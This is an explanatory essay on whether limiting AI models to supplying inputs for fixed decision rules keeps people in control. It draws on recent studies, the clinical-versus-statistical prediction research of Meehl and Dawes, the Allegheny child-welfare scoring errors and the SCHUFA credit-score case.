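# Does confining AI to the inputs of a rule-based decision keep humans in control?

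## What it means to confine AI to the inputs of a rule

Banks, hospitals and public offices often make decisions in two steps. A model estimates something about a case, and a rule turns the estimate into an outcome. Some designers of AI systems use this division to try to keep people in charge. An AI model supplies information, and a procedure that people wrote beforehand determines what happens. The model may be a simple statistical formula or a large language model, which is trained on text and can read documents and answer questions about them.

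Suppose a customer applies for a loan and gives the bank payslips, bank statements and a credit history. A model uses these to estimate a 6% risk of default, the chance that the customer will fail to repay. The bank's written rule approves every application with an estimated risk below 8% and refuses the rest, so the customer gets the loan. The 6% is a score, a number that a model assigns to a case. The 8% is the cut-off, the score at which the outcome changes. The rule is a fixed rule because the same inputs always give the same outcome. Model-generated inputs can also be labels, summaries or facts extracted from documents, which a rule or an official then uses.

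The customer in this example got the loan because the model's output, 6, is less than 8, even though the model doesn't formally decide anything. It is therefore an open question whether the people who wrote the rule control such decisions, and the answer may differ between systems.

### The case for the arrangement

A fixed rule can be made public, so a refused applicant can learn which condition failed and a regulator can compare the rule with the law. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rule engine for legislation, describes a record that links each outcome to a named rule, the values tested and the clause of the statute behind it. By contrast, a language model's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. The developers have an interest in this comparison, but they are right that a rule-based decision can be traced exactly.

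A rule is also repeatable and easy to test. Before adopting the 8% cut-off, the bank's staff can run it over last year's files, count the approvals, and then try 6% and 10%. The staff have to choose among these themselves, because a lower cut-off means fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid, and a model of default can't determine how many such refusals are acceptable to avoid a bad loan. Rules also have an advantage in accuracy, since in experiments formulas have usually combined information better than experts.

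Finally, the model can only return a numerical score. It cannot transfer money, waive a requirement or add a third outcome, so even an absurd score leads to one of two results that the bank foresaw. This limit holds however capable the model is, which appeals to people who worry about what a capable model might do with more freedom.

### Systems that pair language models with fixed rules

Several systems from 2026 put the idea into practice. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) simulated a care home with 30 elderly residents over 200 days. The home had two remedies for loneliness, social events and visits. Every seven days a small language model, Llama 3 8B, assessed the loneliest residents and gave each remedy a priority between 0 and 1. Fixed formulas then adjusted the home's settings based on these priorities. If the average priority for visits exceeded 0.75,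 for instance, the formulas made more residents eligible and raised the probability of a visit by five percentage points, up to a set maximum. In a comparison condition, the language model chose the settings directly, within the same limits.

Mean loneliness at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.607 under the formulas and 0.687 under direct control by the model, a difference of 11.7%. A policy that never changed its settings reached 0.674, so direct control by the model did no better than leaving the settings unchanged. Zhong and colleagues attribute the formulas' better result to their small, bounded steps and their consistency, whereas the model's own choices swung back and forth.

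I̶t is a thin basis for a general claim, though.

Each condition had only four runs. The formulas could add visits but not remove them, and in every run the visit settings rose to the maximum the designers allowed. The setting for social events never changed, because the model's priority for them never passed its cut-off. Zhong and colleagues ran no condition with visits at the maximum from the first day, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using the model's diagnoses well from the effect of more visits. The priority cut-off people chose also mattered, since raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 increased loneliness by 6.4%.

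*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a rule program, using identical facts about lung-cancer patients. Each had to pick the treatment scenario that applied under clinical guidelines. The program's choice matched the scenario in the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The best prompt for a language model, which included the guidelines' own entry rules, reached 59.5%. A prompt to reason step by step reached 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered agreement to 35.4%. The study used small models, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. Still, where a guideline already spells out the steps, there seems little reason to have a model work them out again for every patient.

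*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the division in daily use at a municipal tourism company. Orders arrive mostly as screenshots of chat messages. A language model extracts the order details and picks the matching branch in a tree of pricing conditions, and an ordinary program computes the price. The company processed 3,960 orders this way in six months. The researchers checked 2,598 priced items and found no fatal numeric errors, such as wrong units or totals that did not add up. The unit price matched the company's records for 85.2% of the items. The researchers trace most of the mismatches to garbled text in the screenshots and to discounts that depended on evidence missing from the order, such as a military ID. The checked items came from easier orders, because the researchers first excluded those in which staff had corrected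 the items or the choice of policy.

Fixed rules can also make some of a system's decisions worse. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that retrieves an organisation's policies and has a language model propose a decision. An optional deterministic controller then replaces the proposal. On 600 test cases, adding the controller raised accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%. It changed 401 decisions, of which 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another.

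The average hides how much depended on the task:

| Task (150 cases each) | Without controller | With controller | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% | +59.3 |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2.0 |
| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% | −8.7 |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% | −23.3 |

The correct answer in every conflict case was to send the matter to a human reviewer, which is easy to write into a rule. When those cases are excluded, accuracy is 48.2% with the controller and 58.2% without it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that deterministic control suits explicit prohibitions and clear duties to escalate, but that questions of interpretation need another approach. Their policies were mostly invented for the test, and a single expert set the reference answers. Still, the results fit the same pattern as the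 lung-cancer result, in which a rule works well when its author can say in advance exactly what should happen.

### The weak point is the input

The advantages of a fixed rule do not extend to its inputs. A rule can be no more independent of the model than its inputs are. If the bank's rule uses only the model's score, it adds a cut-off to the model's judgment but otherwise leaves that judgment unchanged.

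Lu and colleagues measured this dependence. They kept the rule program unchanged and successively removed the components that prepared its inputs. Agreement with the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 65.3%, then to 54.5%, and finally to 24.7%, when the program relied on a free-text patient profile and the model's guess at the cancer's stage. The program applied its rules correctly throughout. *CPUNeSy* (2026), which pairs language models with formal checking, similarly warns that in law and medicine a model can misread a contract or a clinical note even when every later inference passes verification.

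In a Dutch experiment reported in *Machina Pauliana* (2026), Boven, Behnke and Graus worked with an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar to code a statute for undoing transactions that harmed a bankrupt debtor's creditors. Language models supplied dates and yes-or-no answers as inputs, including whether the debtor knew, or ought to have known, that creditors would lose out. The final verdict was right in six or seven of ten cases, depending on the model and how many earlier judgments it received. Most of the cases came from a law journal and were harder than usual.

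In one case, a model placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, which would have triggered a legal presumption of knowledge. The program compared the two dates and rejected the presumption. But all three models also marked the debtor's knowledge as unproven, although the court had treated it as established because it had not been sufficiently disputed. The program had nothing to check that answer against, so it accepted it and reached the wrong verdict.

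### How often the model's input settles the outcome

An input is pivotal in a given case if changing it alone would change the outcome. How often the model's input is pivotal roughly measures how much a rule leaves to the model. If the rule only compares the model's score with a cut-off, that score is pivotal in every case, because a score on the other side would reverse the result.

Now let the bank add four requirements that do not come from the model, such as a minimum income and a limit on existing debt. Suppose 80% of applicants pass each one, independently of the others, and the model's score is the fifth requirement. If an applicant must pass all five, the score matters only when the applicant has passed the other four:

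0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

The model is pivotal in 41% of cases. In the other 59% the applicant has already failed something, and no score can help.

If three passes out of five suffice, the score matters only when the applicant has passed exactly two of the other four. There are six possible pairs, and each has a probability of 0.8² × 0.2², or 0.64 × 0.04:

6 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.15

So the same model, with the same score, is pivotal in 15% of cases. The people who write the rule can cut the model's power by almost two thirds without changing the model itself.

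These figures depend on the assumptions. If 95% of applicants pass each of the other requirements, the model is pivotal in 81% of cases under the first rule and about 1% under the second. The figures also assume that the requirements are independent. If applicants always passed or failed the four other requirements together, the model would be pivotal in 80% of cases under the first rule and in none under the second. Extra requirements that nearly everyone meets may look like a safeguard but leave most decisions to the score.

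A rule that requires a pass on every check also lets the model block an applicant who has met every other requirement, but not approve one who has failed any of them. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system that works this way. Fixed rules check the billing codes, and a language model assesses what the rules cannot. The most severe finding determines the result, so the model's finding is decisive when every rule check passes. This may be a sensible precaution for a bank or an insurer, though the person whose claim fails will disagree.

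The calculation also assumes that only one of the five inputs comes from the model. In the Dutch system, the language models supplied all of them. When one model answers all five questions, a single misreading of the file can make several answers wrong at once. Even an input with a narrow name can reflect more of the model's judgment than the name suggests, which researchers call leakage.

### When the score changes and the rule does not

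A change in a pivotal score could change the decision, but the evidence on how often small changes do so is fairly reassuring. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compares language models that scored the same CVs seven times, with a fixed cut-off to label each candidate fit or unfit. At every cut-off between 5 and 95, variation between runs flipped at most 6.0% of labels, and one deterministic model flipped none. Most candidates scored too far from the cut-off for the variation to matter.

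Wording has an effect of similar size. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite consumer complaints about financial firms in different styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about monetary compensation 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Applying a cut-off to a graded score, instead of taking a model's single answer, barely changed this rate. All the systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to style, but in a borderline case, wording could still decide whether the complainant gets any money.

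Replacing the model can have a much larger effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that equally accurate models may give the same person meaningfully different predictions, so an outcome can depend on which model an organisation happens to deploy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that such disagreement may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, and that its effect depends on where the predictions fall. If two models put a customer's risk at 20% and 30%, they disagree considerably, but the bank refuses the loan either way under an 8% cut-off.

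Upgrades of language models have caused larger changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three models score the same machine-learning proposals under the same instructions. The upgrade changed 37% of the top-30% selection for one model, 39% for another and 59% for the third. The third model's new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. People can correct for an upgrade that shifts all scores up or down by moving the cut-off, but no cut-off restores the old selection if the upgrade changes the order of the cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports similar instability in essay grading, where severity changed across five version updates with no consistent direction.

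In September 2026, Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from American lenders, announced that lenders may use either the older Classic FICO credit score or VantageScore 4.0 for an eligible loan. Under its *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026), the existing requirements for working out a loan's score generally stay in force. Fannie Mae added pricing guidance for the new score, so it did not treat the two as fully interchangeable. According to Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, a report that VantageScore hosts on its website, the two models place about 1% of loans in materially different risk classes. For those borrowers, the lender's choice of model may matter as much as anything in the written requirements.

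### Three kinds of control

Human control of such a system can mean that people set the policy, check individual cases, or find and correct errors. An organisation can have one of these kinds of control without the others.

Setting the policy includes writing the rule, choosing the cut-off, and choosing the model and its target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. Choosing a cut-off is difficult without knowing what the scores mean. Cen, Siderius and colleagues observe in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* that many systems' outputs are taken for probabilities merely because they lie between 0 and 1. Unless about eight in a hundred customers with a score of 8% default, the bank's managers have chosen a cut-off without knowing what trade-off it involves.

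People don't always write the rules from scratch. Lu and colleagues had two AI models help to draft their rule code, then tested and reviewed it themselves. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that used a language model to extract 36 rules from the bank's lending policy, in a form that experts can inspect and correct. The same model then judges whether each loan file complies with each rule, and it found 11 of 13 known policy exceptions. People can review the written rules, but the model is no longer confined to the inputs because it also applies those rules.

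Checking the individual case requires someone who can compare the input with the facts and has the authority to change it or to override the result by departing from what the rule or score indicates. The tourism company's staff meet both requirements. They edited the list of items in 47.9% of the screenshot orders, largely because customers' plans had changed or the order had left something out, and they can switch to another policy or another branch before confirming a price. They can check the list because the order records what the customer wants. A bank employee can likewise check an extracted income against a payslip, but the file contains nothing against which to check a 6% risk of default. The eventual outcome would not show whether the estimate was right either, since a customer with a true risk of 6% may repay or default.

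Errors in such scores show up only across many cases. If the bank lends to a thousand customers with a score of 6% and two hundred of them default, something is wrong with the model. The bank can't check its scores for the people it refused in the same way, because they never had a loan to repay. To find errors, people therefore have to record scores and outcomes and search them deliberately. To correct errors, someone needs the power to change the model or the rule. Cen and colleagues propose that developers alert users every time they alter a tool. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 test scorings on a fixed set of examples before using a new version for decisions that matter. People's own work needs the same scrutiny. At Erste Bank, the language model flagged missing collateral that nobody had marked as an exception.

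## Experiments comparing expert judgment with fixed formulas

The claim that formulas combine information better than experts rests on psychological research that began in the 1920s. The American psychologist Paul Meehl brought this research together in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked whether experts or formulas predict better once the facts have been collected. For example, a psychologist may have a patient's test results, life history and interview ratings, and need to predict how the patient will fare. The psychologist can think the material over, which is clinical combination, or enter it into a formula, which is mechanical combination. "Clinical" here describes any judgment in which people weigh the information in their heads, so parole boards and loan officers can also combine information clinically. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005),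 a review of Meehl's contribution, credits him with making the comparison between the two methods a central question of applied psychology.

By 1954, about 20 studies had compared expert judgment with fixed formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest one they know of, a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count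 gave a prediction for everyone.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both figures, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and their own interview with the student. Despite this extra information, their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for female students and less accurate for male students.

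Meehl's question leaves open how the facts were obtained in the first place. Jack Sawyer, another American psychologist, took this up in 1966 in a review of 45 studies. Sawyer separated the gathering of information from its combination, and pointed out that each step can rely on judgment or on a mechanical procedure:

| | Combined by judgment | Combined mechanically |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathered by judgment** | An interviewer talks to a prisoner and recommends parole | A pathologist rates features of a tissue sample and a formula adds up the ratings |
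| **Gathered mechanically** | A psychologist studies a profile of test scores and makes a diagnosis | A formula combines test scores and school grades |

Predictions were better when a formula combined the information, and best when it had both kinds. Sawyer suggested that clinicians may contribute most by recording their judgments in a form that a formula can use.

A model that supplies inputs to a fixed rule belongs in the right-hand column, but its row depends on the model. A credit score computed from payment records is a mechanical measurement, while a language model that reads a case file and rates the seriousness of the problem is doing something much closer to the pathologist's work.

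### What the meta-analyses found

William Grove and four colleagues later searched for every comparison on health or human behaviour published in English since the 1920s. They found 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis and parole to success in training. Grove and Meehl's summary of the results counts a study for one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50% of the time and 60%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the remaining 64 were close to a draw. The full report, published in 2000, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. It also found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the material included clinical interviews.

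Most of the studies gave the clinicians an advantage, because they had all the formula's information and more. No study gave the formula more information than the clinicians. The clinicians' experience and length of training made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which experts do better than formulas, but the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common.

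The 64 draws matter more for control than for accuracy. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count them in favour of formulas, which are generally cheaper. But if a formula and an expert are equally accurate, an organisation can choose between them on other grounds, including which makes it easier for people to set, check and correct decisions.

Later reviews mostly reached similar conclusions. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental-health practitioners, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners' judgment in the most rigorous group of studies. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues report in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that, in hiring and university admissions, combining information by formula matches or beats combining it by judgment, but practitioners seldom use formulas.

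Medicine is a partial exception. In the few studies that compare them, diagnostic prediction rules have rarely outperformed doctors, and the differences seem to come largely from how much suspicion each requires before investigating further. A doctor who investigates at a lower level of suspicion misses fewer illnesses but sends more healthy people for tests, the same kind of trade-off the bank faces in choosing a cut-off.

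### Einhorn's Hodgkin's patients

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study separates the two steps most clearly. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer for which there had been no effective treatment. All the patients died. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the severity of the disease, then rated its overall severity. If they had combined their own observations well, the patients with the worst overall ratings should have died soonest.

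The pathologists' overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports that the correlations between these ratings and survival time were all practically zero, and that some ran in the wrong direction. Einhorn then developed formulas from the pathologists' ratings of individual features and checked them against survival time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe the resulting relationship as modest but significant. The pathologists had recorded features that bore on survival, but their overall ratings did not preserve that information.

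The comparison was not quite even, because the formula was fitted to survival times while the doctors were rating severity. Still, it's hard to see why an expert's rating of the severity of a fatal disease would be unrelated to how long the patient lives.

### Admissions at Oregon

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who had served on an admissions committee at the University of Oregon, found a similar pattern there in predictions of how highly the faculty would rate psychology graduate students some years after admission. The results are correlations, where 0 means the prediction carries no information about the outcome and 1 means a perfect match.

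| Method of prediction | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Average rating by the admissions committee | .19 |
| Formula fitted to test score, college grades and selectivity of the college | .38 |
| The same three facts on a common scale, equally weighted | .48 |

The committee's figure is the least reliable, because a change in its rating scale left only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. None of the correlations is high. A dean who saw such figures objected that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation in outcomes is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable.

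Dawes's explanation is that people, especially experts, are good at choosing and coding information but bad at integrating it. Members of an admissions committee know that test scores and grades both matter and that higher is better. But to compare an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7, they also need to know how much each measure varies among applicants and how well it predicts success, and most of them know neither. People are also inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated the diagnoses of 29 clinical psychologists, and for 26 of them the formula was more accurate than the psychologist.

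Equal weights did better than fitted ones because fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. Dawes estimates that a formula needs 15 or 20 past cases for every input before its fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases. The choice of weights matters little in any case. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tried 10,000 sets of random weights in each of several prediction problems, keeping only the direction of each input correct. On average, these formulas did about as well as formulas that imitated the experts.

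A small calculation shows why this is important for a rule that takes its inputs from a model. Suppose that three inputs each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another. If a rule puts them on a common scale and adds them up, the total correlates with the outcome at

(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / √(3 + 6 × 0.2) = 0.44

The numerator adds up how strongly each input is related to the outcome, and the denominator measures how much the total varies from case to case. If the people who write the rule mistakenly give one input double weight, the correlation falls only to 0.42. If instead one input is unrelated to the outcome and to the other two, it falls to 0.33. The accuracy of such a rule therefore depends much more on who supplies its inputs than on who sets its weights.

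Weights can still change what happens to individuals. According to Dawes, if two inputs are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and a formula that counts the second double correlate at .80. That is high, but at a selective university, admission could still depend on the choice of formula for many applicants. Two such sets of weights may be almost equally accurate, in which case the data give little reason to prefer either and somebody has to choose.

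### The experts supplied the inputs

The experiments support using a fixed rule to combine information, but in all of them people had already done much of the work. They had chosen what to measure and knew whether a higher value of each measure should raise or lower the prediction. In Einhorn's study, they had also examined the samples under a microscope. When an AI model supplies the inputs, it takes over much of the work that Dawes found people do well, while the rule takes over the work they do badly.

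The inputs in these studies could be quite subjective. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman devised a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the duration of the illness to whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Grove and Meehl give results for 343 patients in five outcome groups. Overall, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%, even though the staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their predictions look more accurate. A formula can therefore get good results from impressionistic ratings. But psychiatrists were used to making ratings of this kind, and the people who made them saw the patients in person.

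Studies in which people did the rating can't establish whether inputs generated by a language model are reliable, so that has to be tested separately. A model wouldn't necessarily rate slides or patients worse than a doctor, and it might well be more consistent.

Dawes and colleagues also note that it is not always clear where coding ends and integration begins. Almost every input to a formula already involves some human processing. A pathologist who rates one feature of a slide is coding, while one who rates "overall severity" has combined nine features, though both ratings appear on a form as single numbers. A designer who asks a language model for an overall rating and then applies a cut-off nominally has a fixed rule, but the model has done the combining, and these experiments are no assurance that it does so well. Asking the model for nine specific ratings and combining them with a formula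 is closer to what Einhorn did.

### Accuracy and control

Almost all of this research measured accuracy, and accuracy can improve without anyone gaining control. A study of parole in Pennsylvania, which Dawes and colleagues describe, shows the difference in a process that used no formula. An interviewer met each prisoner and made a recommendation, and the parole board then decided. The board followed the recommendation in all but one of 743 cases, so although it had the legal authority, in practice the interviewer's input determined the result. The interviewers' ratings had almost no correlation with outcomes over the following year (.06 at most), while a formula using three facts from the prisoner's record reached .22. Using the formula would have made the board's predictions somewhat more accurate, but would not by itself have given the board more control over who was released.

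Dawes describes a case in which people had more say, a 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver. The police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point bullet that would stop an assailant more reliably, and civil-liberties and minority groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides called in ballistics experts and argued for particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who studied the dispute and helped to resolve it, asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do. The answers gave them three criteria, which were stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria without recommending any. Since the policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, the researchers weighted them equally. The formula picked a bullet that stopped people more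 effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it.

This is perhaps the best precedent for confining an adviser to the inputs of a rule. The experts had no say in what mattered, and the policymakers no longer had to pretend to be experts on ballistics. Even so, the experts decided a great deal through their ratings. On those ratings, all but eight bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet on the list, so any sensible set of weights would have chosen one of those eight.

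A formula can also make an institution more open. At Oregon, Dawes found that a simple formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee rejected without losing any it accepted. He tested this the following year by quietly passing on to colleagues some applicants who had failed the screening but seemed to have special strengths. None received a rating high enough to have a chance of admission. Goldberg later sent potential applicants a revised formula, with the cut-off and the chances of admission at various scores above it. Although some people called the procedure dehumanising, it let applicants work out where they stood before they paid the fee, which they could not do when the committee deliberated in private.

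### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl also supplied the best-known objection to following a formula without exception. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it. Anyone sensible would override it and predict that the professor will stay home.

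The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep someone from going to the cinema. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. An interviewer may feel that a prisoner has changed, or that an applicant has unusual drive, but it is hard to know how often such impressions are right.

Overriding a formula that answers yes or no improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose the formula is correct in 70 cases out of 100, and an official with no special insight reverses 20 of its answers. About 14 of those 20 answers were correct and 6 were wrong, so the number of correct answers falls from 70 to about 62. To do better than the formula, the official has to find cases, such as the broken leg, in which it is usually wrong, although it is wrong in only 30% of cases overall.

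In experiments, people given a simple rule have generally made less accurate judgments than the rule alone. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which researchers told participants, correctly, that a simple rule picked baseball's most valuable player 70% of the time. Participants would have got 14 answers right by always following the rule. Those who knew a lot about baseball and those who knew little both averaged fewer, and the knowledgeable group did worse than the other, apparently because they used the rule less. The study copied the design of an earlier one by Goldberg, in which experts had a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis but made less accurate diagnoses than the rule. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had run such experiments in only a few settings.

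Field studies of pricing and stock control have had more mixed results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reviews several in which human overrides of automated systems could reduce overall performance. But people sometimes improved on the system when they had information it lacked. For instance, managers deciding how much stock to order could allow for the cost of handling goods inside the shop, which the system did not include.

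The medical exceptions that Dawes and colleagues discuss fit this pattern. In one, an intensive care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. The specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, and so may have noticed signs that the score left out. The next version, APACHE-III, was better than such specialists at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. Dawes and colleagues conclude that people should use what they notice to improve the formula instead of correcting it case by case. This is good advice for facts that recur, but it is of little use to a patient with an unusual condition that the current formula leaves out.

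### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Meehl's example the formula lacks a fact, but an input can also be wrong. Researchers can hardly test the effect of wrong inputs ethically by feeding false scores into real decisions about children. However, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced false scores into such decisions.

Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that condenses hundreds of administrative records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the risk that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the risk of a further call about the same child. Staff see the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the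 case for "mandatory" investigation, but the call worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been receiving wrong data. Database queries made during the call sometimes returned zeros instead of the correct counts or positive entries, such as a family's earlier contacts with the welfare system. Many scores were only slightly off, but some were far too low, and a few were too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score shown to the worker. They excluded cases that the county was legally required to investigate or was already investigating, because the worker had no choice in either. That left 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017.

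The staff did use the tool. Before the launch they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory mark, and afterwards they investigated 71% of those that qualified. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county had no capacity for more.

The staff did not rely only on the displayed score, though. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Cases that should have carried the mandatory mark had about the same chance of investigation whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes suggest that the staff were often right. In the same 11 to 15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been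 too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory mark and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Staff may have spotted some of the mistakes, but one would expect a lower rate anyway because the wrongly marked cases had a lower true risk. Testing whether the mark itself swayed staff requires comparing wrongly marked cases with similar unmarked ones. Fogliato and colleagues did this in a re-analysis of 23,626 referrals, adjusting for the time of year, the individual call worker and the type of allegation. Staff investigated the wrongly marked cases more often than the similar unmarked ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. Only 41 cases were wrongly marked, so the result is no more than a hint that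 people defer to a warning when they need a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

A larger problem of interpretation is that the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the error in a case's score from the case's other features, so families with scores that were too low may really have been in more danger than families with the same true score and no error. Staff may have responded to calls that sounded alarming without realising that the scores were wrong. This makes no difference to the child, but it matters if staff are expected to detect faults. The tool displayed only the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if they had also seen the values behind it. Instead, workers compensated for individual errors while the fault continued to produce new ones.

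If the county had used a fixed rule to investigate every case above a cut-off and close the rest, then even by following the rule exactly, it would have closed cases that staff investigated, because of the same faulty queries.

The Allegheny results can be reconciled with those of the baseball experiment because the people involved had different information. The baseball participants were told how good the rule was and had only their own knowledge of the game to check it against. The hotline staff had the call itself and the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not. Permission to override matters less than what information the person has that the formula lacks. In laboratory experiments on predicting reoffending, where participants have little besides a short description and a score, their predictions have shifted towards the score when researchers altered it.

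Even professionals who have the full file may correct errors in only one direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly severe, but for violent offences they became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low. The hotline staff, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low.

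Overrides also raise the question of which humans are in control. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* considers a supervisor who introduces an algorithm to serve certain aims and agents who make the final decisions. The agents are meant to correct the algorithm, but they may work against the supervisor's aims because they disagree or lack information, and so become political and ethical decision-makers themselves. This can do harm. Research on bail in Kentucky found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention after the scores were introduced.

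In Allegheny the staff's discretion had the opposite effect, narrowing the racial gap in investigations. After the launch, staff investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases, according to Fogliato and colleagues. If the county had investigated the same number of cases in order of score, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. The gap was smaller because staff also considered information that was not in the score. They did not treat the scores of Black children and other children differently.

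De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the staff's success partly to their continued access to the original records and enough time to look at them. They also stress that the staff had learned to screen calls before there was a score, and so had practice reading the raw data. The study does not establish whether people who joined the hotline after August 2016 would have done as well.

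## The German credit score that a European court called a decision

In Allegheny County, call workers saw a score and then decided whether to investigate. Many lenders say they use credit scores in a similar way. Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that European companies used to assume the legal limits on automated decisions did not apply if a person took the last step. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court rejected that assumption in a case about SCHUFA, a private company that sells credit scores to German banks, phone companies and shops.

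PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the case began in July 2018, when a woman whom the court papers call OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to list the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. SCHUFA, which owned the model, was using the argument for confining a model to the inputs of a decision.

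The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the law.

### Which step was the decision?

The law in question was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It protects people from decisions based entirely on automated processing, including profiling, when those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or finances. The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

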